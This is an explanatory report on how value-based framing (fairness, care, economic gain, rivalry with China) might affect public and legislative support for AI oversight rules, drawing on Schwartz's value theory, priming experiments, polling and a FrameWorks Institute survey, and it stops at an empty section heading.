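# Value framing of AI risk and support for AI oversight among the public and legislators

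## What is value framing, and how would one know that it works?

A value frame is a message that presents an issue as a matter of upholding or violating a particular value, such as fairness, safety or national strength. People on every side of the argument over artificial intelligence (AI) use value frames, and they often use different ones for the same policy. Take a bill under which independent experts would have to test the most capable AI systems before developers release them. One supporter might write:

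> Everyone deserves fair treatment from the systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Independent testing protects the people a faulty system would hurt.

Another might write:

> Customers buy technology they can rely on. Independent testing will help American companies win those customers and keep the profits here.

Advocates can promote the same AI rule, with the same testers and penalties, on either fairness or economic grounds. Does the choice of message change how many citizens or legislators support AI oversight, meaning binding rules on those who develop or use AI (testing, audits, incident reporting, liability, licensing)? The answer is not obvious, because the economic message may reach people who are unmoved by appeals to fairness, but it may also remind them that rules cost money.

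"Moral" and "economic" are also loose labels. Saving someone's job is an economic aim and, to most people, a moral one. Researchers need some account of what the kinds of value are before they can say that one works better than another.

### Schwartz's circle of values

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published what has become one of the most cited theories in social psychology. He treats values as broad goals that people carry from one situation to the next and rank in different orders. An attitude has a particular object, such as a bill or a company; a value applies to bills, companies and family quarrels alike. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, distinguishes ten values by the motive behind each, and holds that people in all cultures recognise them. Nine of the ten fall into four groups:

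- **Self-transcendence:** universalism (understanding and protecting all people, and nature) and benevolence (the welfare of the people one deals with regularly).
- **Self-enhancement:** power (status, and control over people and resources) and achievement (success by the standards of one's society).
- **Conservation:** security (safety and stability, for oneself and for society), conformity (restraint of acts that would upset others or break rules) and tradition (respect for inherited customs).
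- **Openness to change:** self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (excitement and novelty).

Hedonism, the tenth, means pleasure for oneself and lies between openness to change and self-enhancement.

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle with two axes. Self-transcendence lies opposite self-enhancement, and openness to change lies opposite conservation. Opposing values conflict because it is hard to serve both with the same act. For example, an executive who delays a profitable product because it treats some customers unfairly serves universalism but gives up money and market share. According to i2Insights' *Understanding values* (2022), a plain-language summary of the theory, people everywhere experience this conflict between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. They can still hold both values, and many people compete hard at work and give generously at home.

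Neighbouring values on the circle share a motive. Security lies next to power, for instance, because both motivate people to control threats. Their closeness is important for messages about AI.

Researchers measure values with questionnaires, four of which Schwartz presents in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments*. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In the later Portrait Values Questionnaires, each item describes a person, such as someone who thinks it important to avoid upsetting others, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them. The revised version has 57 portraits and a six-point scale (Scharfbillig, Cieciuch and Davidov, 2024, *One and the same*). Most people rate nearly every value as important, so analysts subtract each person's average from their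 answers to see which values that person puts ahead of others.

*What do we need kids for* (Tartakovsky and Mizrahi, 2025) gave a 57-item version to 1,122 young Jewish Israelis without children. Self-transcendence correlated with self-enhancement at −0.56, and openness to change with conservation at −0.61. These correlations support the circle less strongly than they appear to, because subtracting each person's average score creates some of the opposition. Each person's scores must then sum to zero, so a high score in one place forces lower scores elsewhere. With four groups of equal weight and spread, the average correlation between groups would be −0.33 even if the values had no structure. The observed correlations are well beyond that, but they still allow for many people who rate both fairness and success above their own average.

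*An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports evidence for the theory from 82 countries. Individuals differ a lot in how they rank the ten values, but the average ranking is similar in most societies. Benevolence and universalism usually come near the top and power near the bottom. An appeal to power therefore invokes a value that most audiences rate low, at least on questionnaires.

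Schwartz and colleagues (2012) later divided the circle into 19 values. Power splits into dominance (control over people) and resources (control through wealth). Security splits into personal and societal security. Universalism splits into concern for equal treatment, tolerance, and care for nature, and benevolence splits into caring and being dependable. The revised list also adds humility and "face", the wish to maintain one's public image. The four broad groups remain, and most studies still use either those or the original ten values.

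In Robert Cloninger's model of personality, "self-transcendence" is a spiritual trait, a tendency to lose oneself in an experience and to feel part of a larger whole. Schwartz's use of the term has no mystical meaning. He considered spirituality as a possible eleventh value but dropped it because he did not find it in all cultures. A finding about Cloninger's trait and attitudes to technology is therefore not evidence about appeals to care and fairness.

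### Where messages about AI fall

The theory fixes the positions of the values, but placing a given message on the circle takes judgement. For five common messages about AI, a reasonable placement looks like this:

| Message | Most direct appeal | Place on the circle | Another plausible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes biased decisions about jobs and loans | Universalism (equal treatment) | Self-transcendence | Personal security, for readers who expect to be on the losing end |
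| Chatbots harm children | Benevolence (care) | Self-transcendence | Security of the family; tradition, in messages about how children should grow up |
| AI will take people's jobs | Power over resources (wealth) | Self-enhancement | Personal security (a steady income); benevolence, when the jobs belong to others |
| The country must stay ahead of China | Power as dominance; achievement | Self-enhancement | Societal security (protection from a rival) |
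| AI could cause human extinction | Security (survival) | Conservation | Universalism (the welfare of all people) |

Only the first two rows fit fairly well into one group of values. Job loss is the hardest to place. "AI will cost you the raise you were counting on" appeals to wealth, while "AI could leave you unable to pay the rent" appeals to security, which belongs to a different group. Rivalry with China is split in the same way, because the same sentence appeals to readers who want their own country to dominate the technology and to readers who are simply afraid of what a hostile government would do with it.

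Polling hints at how Americans interpret these messages. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans rated protecting workers as a high priority for government policy on AI. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the overall shares, which were about eight in ten each for protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, and slightly under half for competing with China. If people heard "jobs" and "China" as versions of the same appeal to wealth and status, we would expect the ratings to be closer. The gap fits better with the idea that most people hear worker protection as a matter of safety or care. This is only weak evidence,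 since people can rate two goals differently for many reasons.

This ambiguity is a practical problem for experiments. If a job-loss message labelled "economic" raises support for a rule, the effect might come from self-enhancement, security or sympathy for workers such as truck drivers. It helps to write narrower messages and to ask respondents afterwards what they thought the message was about.

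### Other things that change along with the value

A fair test of a value frame varies only the value, which is hard to do. The second message at the start of this section, for example, also makes a factual claim, that testing will win customers for American companies. A reader who had never thought of that may support the rule because of the claim, with no change in which values feel relevant. To isolate the effect of the value, a study has to give both groups the same facts, or facts of equal strength.

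Survey researchers call the requirement that versions of a message differ only in the feature under study, both in what the text states and in what readers infer, "information equivalence". Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tried to meet this requirement in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposed AI rules. The proposals varied at random in their purpose (people's safety or technological innovation), in who would write them (governments or technology firms) and in whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Before choosing, respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI, at similar length and with similar specificity, and the options had parallel, neutral labels.

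The safety proposals won more often, by 12 percentage points, a gap roughly four times as large as those for the other two features. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the rule itself, so their result shows that people prefer rules meant for safety to rules meant for innovation, but not whether a safety argument wins more support than an innovation argument for the same rule.

Emotional tone is another confound. The story of one named child who was harmed will upset readers more than a sentence about child safety, although both appeal to benevolence. If a researcher compares that story with a dry paragraph about economic growth, any difference could be due to fear or anger rather than the values. It would be better to compare a calm fairness message with a calm economic one, or an alarming version of each.

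Sometimes a message changes the topic as well as the value it appeals to. Data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, have become a political issue. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), they were a major factor for over half of voters in the November midterms, and earlier CBS polling linked public scepticism to worries about the environment and local resources. A message about a data center and the local water supply might well persuade people, but it would not show that appealing to an economic or environmental *value* raises support for testing AI systems, because the message is about the data center.

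Comparisons of real statements can have all of these problems at once. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed US voters quotations from public figures without naming the speakers. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment. Forty-four per cent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man". Thirty-five per cent agreed with the investor David Sacks that the country should clear away red tape to help its companies win. The Pope asks for something mild that few would reject, Hawley condemns a whole technology, and Sacks argues against regulation. Because the quotations differ in the facts they assert, in tone and in policy, the percentages can't be read as a ranking of care, jobs and national advantage. The survey also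 measured agreement with each statement, not how reading it affected support for a rule.

### What a message might change

Studies of AI messages differ in what they measure to decide whether a message "works". The loosest measure is concern, which is very sensitive to wording. In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in Reuters's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers and 62% said that it could get out of control and risk humanity's future. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from the same month, covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, compared with 65% for the elimination of many jobs and 73% for AI hacking secure computers. Many people evidently think that a catastrophe could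 happen without thinking it likely.

People who are concerned about AI may not support a rule to govern it. Someone can dread losing a job to AI and still doubt that the government would regulate it well. Support also depends on the rule. In Toscano and Stone's national sample, about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harms to children, 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI, and 62% thought states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes. A message might therefore raise support for liability without affecting support for licensing.

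Salience, meaning how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, can change even when support doesn't. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of Americans who wanted more regulation rose six points, to 66%, between December 2025 and October 2026. Over the same period, the share who put AI among the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus tripled, from 7% to 21%. AI still ranked far below the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). A legislator deciding how to vote probably cares about salience at least as much as support.

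Studies can also measure action, such as signing a petition, writing to a representative, voting, or, for legislators, reading a briefing or sponsoring a bill. Action takes effort, so it is harder to shift than a survey answer. It can also be hard to interpret. A click on a link shows that the message caught someone's attention, but people also click on things they disagree with.

### Random assignment, effect size and power

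A poll can show that people who care about fairness support AI rules more than others do, but not that a fairness message made anyone more supportive, because those people also differ in education, politics, age and much else. Experimenters deal with this by randomly assigning each respondent to the fairness message, the economic message or a control group that reads only a description of the rule. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure, so a difference in support beyond what chance would produce must come from the message. Without the control group, a researcher could learn that one message produces more support than the other, but not whether either increases support compared with the description alone, or whether both reduce it.

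The usual measure of the difference is the effect size *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers (a measure of how widely individual answers spread):

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

If support on a seven-point scale has a standard deviation of 1.5, then *d* = 0.1 means a shift of 0.15 points. For a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, the standard deviation is 0.5, and *d* = 0.1 means a shift of five percentage points. Psychologists would conventionally call this effect small, but a five-point shift is large in a close vote.

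Small effects need big samples. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80% while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. With *n* people in each group, the difference in standardised averages has a standard error of about √(2/*n*). To reach 80% power the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% test plus 0.84 for the power), which gives

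$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2} \text{ per group.}$$

Detecting an effect of 0.5 takes 64 people per group, an effect of 0.2 takes 400, and an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,600. Comparing two frames with each other usually takes more people than comparing either with a control group. If a fairness message has an effect of 0.15 and an economic message an effect of 0.10, the difference between them is 0.05, and detecting it takes about 6,400 people per group.

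A study that falls far short of these numbers can miss a real effect or exaggerate it. Suppose the true effect is 0.1 and each group has 200 people. The study will find a statistically significant effect only about 17% of the time, so a null result is weak evidence that the framing doesn't work. An estimate must also reach about 0.2 to be significant, so any significant estimate will be at least about twice the true effect.

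### Current support, and the ceiling it creates

Large majorities of Americans already want AI regulated. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 2,980 people in which 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The share was 86% among Democrats, 68% among Republicans and 73% among people who use AI every day. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI (MediaPost, *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation*, 2026). Navigator Research's figure is lower, at 66%, perhaps because respondents had to say they wanted "more" regulation than now, but only 12% wanted less. Support extends beyond the United States, with averages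 above the midpoint of the scale in all seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

High support limits what any message can add. Suppose a message persuades one in ten of the people who do not yet support a rule. If half the public already supports the rule, the message raises support by five points, an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, which a study can detect with 1,600 people per group. If 76% already support it, the message adds only 2.4 points, and a study needs around 5,000 people per group to detect that. A study could easily miss this smaller effect, even though the message is equally persuasive, and a careless reader would conclude that framing does not matter.

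How much room support has to rise depends on the audience and the question. Republicans have more room to move than Democrats, so a message could look better suited to conservatives than it is. A seven-point scale can pick up a shift from mild to strong support that a yes-or-no question would miss. Questions that mention a downside of the rule, such as slower innovation or higher prices, should leave more people undecided. Salience has plenty of room to rise, since only 21% of Americans place AI among their top five issues. Where three-quarters of the public supports regulation, an opponent's message has far more people to win over than a supporter's does.

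## How could appealing to a value change support for a rule?

Political scientists who study framing often treat an attitude as a weighted sum. In the version that Dennis Chong and James Druckman use, a person judges a proposal on several considerations. Each has an evaluation *v* (how good or bad the proposal looks on that count) and a weight *w* (how much that count matters to the person at the moment), and the weights add up to one:

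$$\text{attitude} = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

People don't consciously do this calculation. The formula is useful because it separates two things that a message can change, and studies of AI messages often change both at once.

A hypothetical voter is considering a rule that requires independent testing of AI systems. She rates the rule +3 on protecting people and −2 on prosperity, because she expects the tests to cost companies money. If she weighs the two equally, her support is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = +0.5, which is lukewarm. A fairness message makes her think mainly about the people a faulty system would hurt, which shifts the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 and raises her support to +1.5. A message about growth and jobs that neither criticizes the rule nor mentions how testing affects either might instead shift the weights to 0.3 and 0.7. Her support would then be −0.5, meaning she opposes the rule.

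Advocates who talk about prosperity rarely stop there, of course. They go on to argue that testing is good for business. If that argument persuades her, the rule's score on prosperity goes from −2 to +1, and her support is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = +1.6, even though she is still thinking mostly about money. The full set of combinations looks like this:

| What she is thinking about (weights on protection and prosperity) | She thinks testing hurts business (−2) | She thinks testing helps business (+1) |
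|---|---|---|
| Mostly protection (0.7, 0.3) | +1.5 | +2.4 |
| Both equally (0.5, 0.5) | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Mostly prosperity (0.3, 0.7) | −0.5 | +1.6 |

The value a message invokes matters a lot in this example, but an experimenter could miss this by comparing a plain fairness message (+1.5) with a prosperity message that includes the business argument (+1.6). The results are almost the same because emphasizing prosperity lowers the voter's support by 2 points and the business argument raises it by 2.1. If she came to believe the business argument without thinking any harder about money, her support would be higher, at +2.0.

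The value a message appeals to and whether it argues for or against the rule are separate variables. An experiment can separate their effects by including the claim about business in each message for some readers and leaving it out for others. The label "economic frame" alone doesn't show which cell of the table a study's message belongs in.

The example favours fairness only because of the scores in it. Moving some weight, Δ*w*, from consideration *b* to consideration *a* changes the attitude by

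$$\Delta w \, (v_a - v_b)$$

so emphasising a value helps when the rule scores better on that value than on the one it displaces. Someone who thinks testing does little for safety (+1) but a great deal for American exports (+3) would become more supportive after a message about prosperity.

The model also implies that a weak argument for a rule can reduce support for it. Suppose the voter whose support is +1.5 starts to consider something new, such as national prestige, on which testing scores +1. If the new consideration gets a weight of 0.2, her support falls to 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. This result depends on the assumption that people average their reasons. If they add them instead, any argument in favour raises support. It is not obvious which is closer to what people do when they read a leaflet about AI.

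### What the value circle adds

In the weighted sum, giving one consideration more weight means giving all the others less. Schwartz's theory predicts more specifically that values sharing a motive will rise together, values on the opposite side of the circle will fall, and values at right angles will stay the same. Someone who has just read about applicants unfairly refused loans should, for a while, care more about honesty and helpfulness and less about wealth and status, while their feelings about tradition or excitement should barely change.

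If this is right, the choice of message also affects support for rules it doesn't mention, which psychologists call spillover. Suppose the voter is next asked about a second rule, under which AI companies must compensate the people they harm. She scores it +3 on protection and −2 on prosperity, and has heard no business case for it. While the prosperity message keeps her weights at 0.3 for protection and 0.7 for prosperity, her support for compensation is −0.5, compared with +0.5 if she had read nothing. The same message has raised her support for testing to +1.6, so a campaigner who polled only on testing would think it had succeeded and miss the drop in support for compensation.

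*Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) reports five experiments at Cardiff University that tested the prediction about opposing values. In Experiment 1, 175 students ranked 16 values by importance. Most of them then saw an invented ranking, presented as the average for other Cardiff students, with four values from one part of the circle at the top (for example loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace). They compared it with their own ranking, read a description of people who hold those values, and explained in writing why students would rank those values so highly. A control group instead memorised terms from a passage about the psychology of memory. Finally, everyone ranked 16 different values, so that any change would have to appear in values the experimenters had not mentioned.

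Students who had seen self-transcendence values at the top moved other values of that kind, such as social justice and forgiveness, up by an average of 2.3 places and moved self-enhancement values, such as wealth and authority, down by 2.6. In the control group, neither changed by more than 0.3 places. Promoting self-enhancement had the opposite effect, raising self-enhancement values by 2.3 places and lowering self-transcendence values by 2.5. Values on the other axis (openness to change and conservation) did not change significantly in either case. Promoting openness or conservation similarly raised values of the promoted kind and lowered those at the other end of that axis.

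Part of the fall is arithmetic, because some values in a ranking must drop when others rise. But that alone would have spread the loss over the other three groups, at about 0.8 places each, and nearly all of it fell on the opposite group. The invented ranking can't easily explain this either, because it placed the opposing values no lower, on average, than the unrelated ones. A bigger worry is that students who are told what their peers supposedly admire, and then have to write in defence of it, may change their answers to fit in. Only nine voiced suspicion about the study's purpose, and the researchers excluded them, but people can go along with a suggestion without suspecting anything. Maio and colleagues themselves call the procedure heavy-handed.

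The other four experiments used priming, which means exposing people to words or images that bring an idea to mind without arguing for it. Experiment 5 is the most relevant to messages about AI because it covers the axis from self-enhancement to self-transcendence. In what was presented as a memory task, 112 students memorised and sorted words about achievement (ambitious, successful), benevolence (helpful, forgiving) or food. They then spent five minutes on a word-search puzzle. Afterwards, the researcher said he had run out of money and asked whether they would take part in further studies unpaid, for between 10 minutes and two hours. The table gives the average results in standard deviations from the overall mean.

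| Words the students sorted | Words found in the puzzle | Time volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | +0.71 | −0.73 |
| Food (control) | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Benevolence | −0.54 | +0.85 |

Students who had sorted achievement words did better at the puzzle and offered less help than the control group. Those who had sorted benevolence words offered more help than the control group and did worse at the puzzle, though the difference in puzzle scores fell just short of statistical significance.

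Experiments 2 to 4 tested the other axis and gave weaker results. In Experiment 2, students who had unscrambled sentences about tradition were more modest about their faults than the control group, and those who had unscrambled sentences about excitement were less modest, but neither group differed from the control group in how highly they rated their good qualities. In Experiments 3 and 4, the researchers primed security or self-direction, then measured either how soon students cleaned up after using a leaky pen and sticky crayons or how many quiz answers they wanted to learn more about. In both experiments, the two primed groups differed from each other as the circle predicts, but neither differed significantly from the control group. These results don't show whether the words strengthened the value they named, weakened its opposite, or did a little of both.

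The effects in Experiment 5 are so large that they are hard to believe. The two primed groups differed by about 1.6 standard deviations in how much time they volunteered. With only about 36 students per group, the study was likely to overestimate any effect that was not very large. Other laboratories have since failed to reproduce several well-known priming results. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because Experiment 1 found the same direction using a different method. Solving puzzles and doing favours for a researcher are also very different from supporting a law.

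Maio and colleagues also suggest that the opposition between two values may depend on context. Wealth and helpfulness may seem more compatible to someone who has just listed philanthropists than to someone who has just listed corporate leaders. Similarly, the AI message "Customers will buy systems that treat them fairly" presents profit as a result of fair treatment, and it might activate self-enhancement without weakening self-transcendence much. But Maio and colleagues point out that people may see saving energy as a sacrifice for others even when it saves them money. Readers could likewise still see AI safety rules as a cost to business, however good the commercial case for them is.

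### How far can anyone change a person's values?

Bringing a value to mind for a few minutes is different from changing how important it is to someone. In *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) reviewed experiments that tried to change a value's importance. They searched five databases and found 25 experiments in 14 articles published between 1998 and 2019. The review includes Maio's Experiment 1 but not his priming experiments, which did not measure how important people thought the values were.

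Twenty of the 25 experiments were designed to change self-transcendence values, alone or along with other values. Four were designed to find change across the whole circle of values, and one dealt with openness to change. None was designed to change self-enhancement values alone. The evidence is therefore much better on whether people can be led to care more about others than on whether they can be led to care more about money.

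The methods varied widely:

- **Persuasion and self-persuasion.** Israeli students spent 30 minutes reading evidence on the benefits of helping others, recalling a time when they had helped someone and writing an essay in favour of benevolence. The importance they gave to self-transcendence rose by 0.53 standard deviations.
- **Identification with a character.** German teenagers watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild*. Universalism became more important to them (*d* = 0.40) and conservation less so (*d* = 0.53).
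- **Cultural cues.** Students at home in both Chinese and Western culture looked at ten pictures from one or the other. Western pictures raised openness and self-enhancement (*d* = 0.40), and Chinese pictures raised self-transcendence and conservation (*d* = 0.43).
- **Reflection.** Some experimenters had people list reasons for and against a value, think about their own death, or remember a parent comforting them.
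- **A new environment.** Four people lived for 180 days in a sealed simulation of a space mission.

Nearly all of these experiments found a significant change in the importance of at least one value, usually a small to medium one. One exception was an attempt to make students doubt the value of freedom, which made them less confident in their view of it but no less favourable to it. The high success rate probably overstates how often such experiments work, because journals often do not publish failed ones, as Russo and colleagues acknowledge. The samples were also small and mostly made up of undergraduates. The space simulation produced by far the largest changes, but it had only four participants and no control group. Its results also fit the circle badly, since benevolence rose while universalism, its neighbour, fell.

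Some experiments on reflection suggest that values are easier to attack than one might expect. Many people have never had to defend equality, for example, and have few arguments ready for it. A message attacking equality made American students less favourable to it. But British students who wrote down reasons for or against equality before reading an attack on it later rated it higher than a control group did (*d* = 0.57). A fairness message about AI could therefore be more effective if it also gives people reasons to care about fair treatment, at least where opponents are likely to reply.

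Only two of the 25 experiments checked whether the change lasted. In a study of 58 students, the Israeli programme still had an effect of 0.43 four weeks later. In a Japanese experiment, people imagined how they would feel if they achieved each value, and rated the values as more important straight afterwards. Three months later, the increase remained only for protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suspect that the last two may have stayed higher partly because Japanese leaders talked a lot about justice and order at the time. According to Maio and colleagues, the technique on which they based Experiment 1 had changed the values it targeted for more than six months in older research. Nobody had tested whether the opposing values stayed lower for as long.

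### Do appeals to money and status make later campaigns harder?

In September 2010, five British charities and campaign groups, including WWF, Oxfam and Friends of the Earth, published *Common Cause*, a report by Tom Crompton of WWF-UK. It drew on research into values to argue that campaigners should be wary of appeals to money and status, even when these work. Common Cause Foundation (2010), the organisation that grew out of the report, describes it as the first work to bring together research on cultural values and framing. Maio's experiments directly influenced the campaign. According to a case study for the REF, the UK's assessment of university research, the campaign's guide for charities often cites the Cardiff evidence and had more than 7,000 downloads.

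Crompton argues that people who care about the common good are more likely to act on "bigger-than-self" problems such as poverty and climate change. Appealing to their financial interests, he says, brings self-interested values to mind, and these suppress concern for others. In excerpts reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Working with our Cultural Values*, he distinguishes *activating* a way of thinking from *strengthening* it. A few words can activate it, and each activation makes the next one easier. Resurgence's *Finding Common Cause* likens a value to a muscle that grows with exercise. Public policies and institutions exercise values too, so a law that people see as serving their own interests could strengthen self-interested values. On this account, charities that promote home insulation as a way to save money may get many homes insulated but leave the public less willing to support the next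 climate law.

Among arguments for AI rules, Crompton would probably worry most about those that appeal to rivalry with China. He describes a "self-interest frame" in which nations, like individuals, rightly pursue their own economic advantage, and alliances last only as long as interests coincide. A campaign might win a domestic testing law by promising that the law will keep America ahead. If Crompton is right, the campaign would also have spread a view of the world in which an international agreement on AI makes little sense.

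One of the two main replies to this is that values are too stable for a message to do them much damage. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 and over from 2008 to 2020 and measured their values seven times. The correlation between a person's order of values at the start and at the end averaged 0.61, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. They also measured whether people who gave a value more importance than other people did at the start still did so later. The average correlation was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. People's values can hardly have changed much in the first year, so most of the gap between these figures and 1 is probably noise in the questionnaire. Over eleven more years of advertising, politics and charity appeals, the correlation fell by only another 0.09.

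The other reply is that campaigners have to start from what people care about. A man might give protection a weight of 0.1 and prosperity a weight of 0.9. If he scores testing at +3 for protection and −2 for prosperity, like the voter above, his support is −1.5. A fairness message that shifts 0.2 of his weight from prosperity to protection raises his support only to −0.5. Convincing him that testing helps business (+1) raises it to +1.2 without changing his weights. Moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy from values the audience already holds, relies on the same reasoning.

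Crompton's supporters dispute that many people are like this man. Common Cause Foundation's *What about people for whom extrinsic values are particularly important?* argues that everyone expresses all of these values at one time or another, so almost everyone can respond to an appeal to the common good. Benevolence and universalism rank high on average in most societies, which offers some support for this view. For most audiences, then, appealing to what people care about may mean appealing to care and fairness anyway.

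The experiments that Russo and colleagues reviewed partly support each side. A single half-hour session changed participants' values for at least a month, which is evidence against the idea that values are immovable. In a few studies, including Maio's, the opposing values changed as well, as Crompton would expect. But in the sessions with the strongest evidence, participants wrote essays, or compared themselves with their peers and explained the difference. A voter who glances at a leaflet about AI and jobs does neither, so an effect of 0.4 or 0.5 is best seen as an upper limit for an ordinary campaign message, whose true effect is probably far smaller.

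All of this is consistent with Crompton's claim, which is about thousands of messages and the policies that go with them. The Dutch study doesn't refute him either. Its correlations would stay high if everyone's values drifted in the same direction, and although power became less important to the youngest generation, nobody knows what would have happened without a decade of appeals to self-interest. But Crompton's advice to campaigners assumes that repeated short appeals to money or status make people care less about others. The comparison with a muscle is only an analogy, and none of the 25 experiments repeated such appeals and then checked for this effect months later.

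An AI campaigner who dropped an economic argument shown to raise support for testing would therefore give up a measured benefit to avoid a speculative harm. The short-term version of the worry is better supported, and researchers could easily check it by asking people who read the economic message about a second rule that has no obvious business case, such as compensation for victims.

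## Do appeals to care and fairness raise support for AI regulation?

Appeals to care and fairness may raise support for AI regulation, but the most relevant experiments don't show by how much. In some, researchers showed people a fairness message and then asked them about AI rules, but published no estimate of its effect on their answers. In others, researchers published clear results about concern, fear or hope, which are only indirect evidence about care and fairness.

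### Fairness, rights and justice

The most direct attempt to answer this question is *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners from the FrameWorks Institute, a Washington think tank that studies how to talk about social problems. It draws on three online survey experiments with 7,867 US adults, plus interviews and focus groups. The institute says in its methods supplement that the surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023. The second probably ran later, because it tested values the researchers had first tried out in focus groups in August 2023. Either way, the answers are several years old.

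In the second survey, 2,931 people read one of twelve messages or no message. Three messages opened with an explicit value. The fairness message began with the belief that all people should have what they need to do well, whatever their origins, skin colour or income. The rights message began with everyone's fundamental rights, and the justice message with everyone's claim to impartial and reasonable treatment. The rest of the text was nearly identical in all three: private profit comes before the public interest, the results are worst for "Black, Brown, and low-income communities", and people must come together to demand corporate accountability.

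Each message stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds. Participants then rated ten policies from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", including:

- a right for citizens to sue companies whose AI products cause harm;
- yearly checks of AI products for bias, and two published independent audits of the data used to train them;
- limits on the personal data that companies can accumulate;
- a new federal commission to regulate AI.

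The researchers warned respondents that some of these policies might raise taxes, which probably left more room for support to rise than there would have been without the warning. They combined related answers into scores from 0 to 100.

This design mostly suits the question because it randomly assigns value messages and measures support for binding rules. But neither the guide nor the supplement estimates how the fairness, rights or justice message changed that support. The guide says the justice message helped people see that biased AI harms communities of colour and low-income communities, but gives no figure for this effect. The supplement's four graphs cover other messages: an explanation of biased data, a description of the people who build AI, and two metaphors in which AI "echoes" or "amplifies" society's biases. They show changes in beliefs about AI, all between about 2% and 7% relative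 to the control group. For example, people who read that AI echoes the interests of the powerful agreed 6.5% more that biased generative AI causes harm.

The claim about justice is weaker than it looks. Readers of the justice message had just learned that AI causes "disproportionate harm" to Black, Brown and low-income communities when the survey asked them whether biased AI disproportionately affects people of color. They could have agreed because they remembered the message, without caring more about justice.

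The institute set out to build support for regulation, measured that support in all three surveys and advises campaigners on what to say, so it had every reason to publish a success. The missing policy result therefore suggests that the value messages had no large effect on policy support. It is much weaker evidence that they had no effect at all, because the survey was too small to detect a modest one. If the researchers split the sample evenly, each of the thirteen groups had about 225 people. By the sample-size rule from the first section, the smallest effect they could reliably detect was about 0.26 standard deviations, or 13 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. That is far more than most campaigners would hope for from a paragraph of text.

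Combining the fairness, rights and justice groups would lower the smallest detectable effect only to about 0.22, because all 675 people would still be compared with the same 225 in the control group. Comparing the three value messages with the other nine messages would lower it to 0.12, but that would be a different test, because several of the nine also appealed to the public's wellbeing.

The institute could have detected smaller effects with the same number of people by asking about the policies before the message as well as after it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of whether describing AI in human terms affects opinion, measured attitudes at both points. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers removes about half of the variance in the later ones, and the smallest effect that a study like the institute's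 could detect would fall from 0.26 to 0.19. The 2026 study also includes a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks from AI, to check whether a single reading session can shift opinion at all. A check like that would make a null result for a fairness message easier to interpret.

Small groups also make false alarms a problem. If none of the twelve messages works, a researcher who counts any result below the usual 5% threshold should still expect 0.6 false alarms per outcome. The institute also considered "marginal" results below 10%, although it doesn't usually base recommendations on them. At that threshold, the expected number is 1.2.

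Even a large, clear increase in support would not have shown that the appeal to fairness caused it. The messages also named racial groups, which may have won over some readers and put off others. They blamed corporations, and someone who dislikes big companies may support a right to sue them for that reason alone. They ended with a demand for accountability, while the control group read nothing. The survey also included a message criticising the status quo, which made the same complaints about profit and about harm to the same communities but left out the opening statement about fairness, rights or justice. Comparing it with the justice message would have come closer to isolating the value's effect, but the institute's analysis compared each message only with the control group.

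The interviews were more encouraging. After reading that powerful interests control AI, some interviewees began to suggest data transparency and better regulation of the industry. But the interviews had no control group, and people may start proposing solutions after several minutes of talking about a problem, regardless of what they read.

### Headlines about present harms

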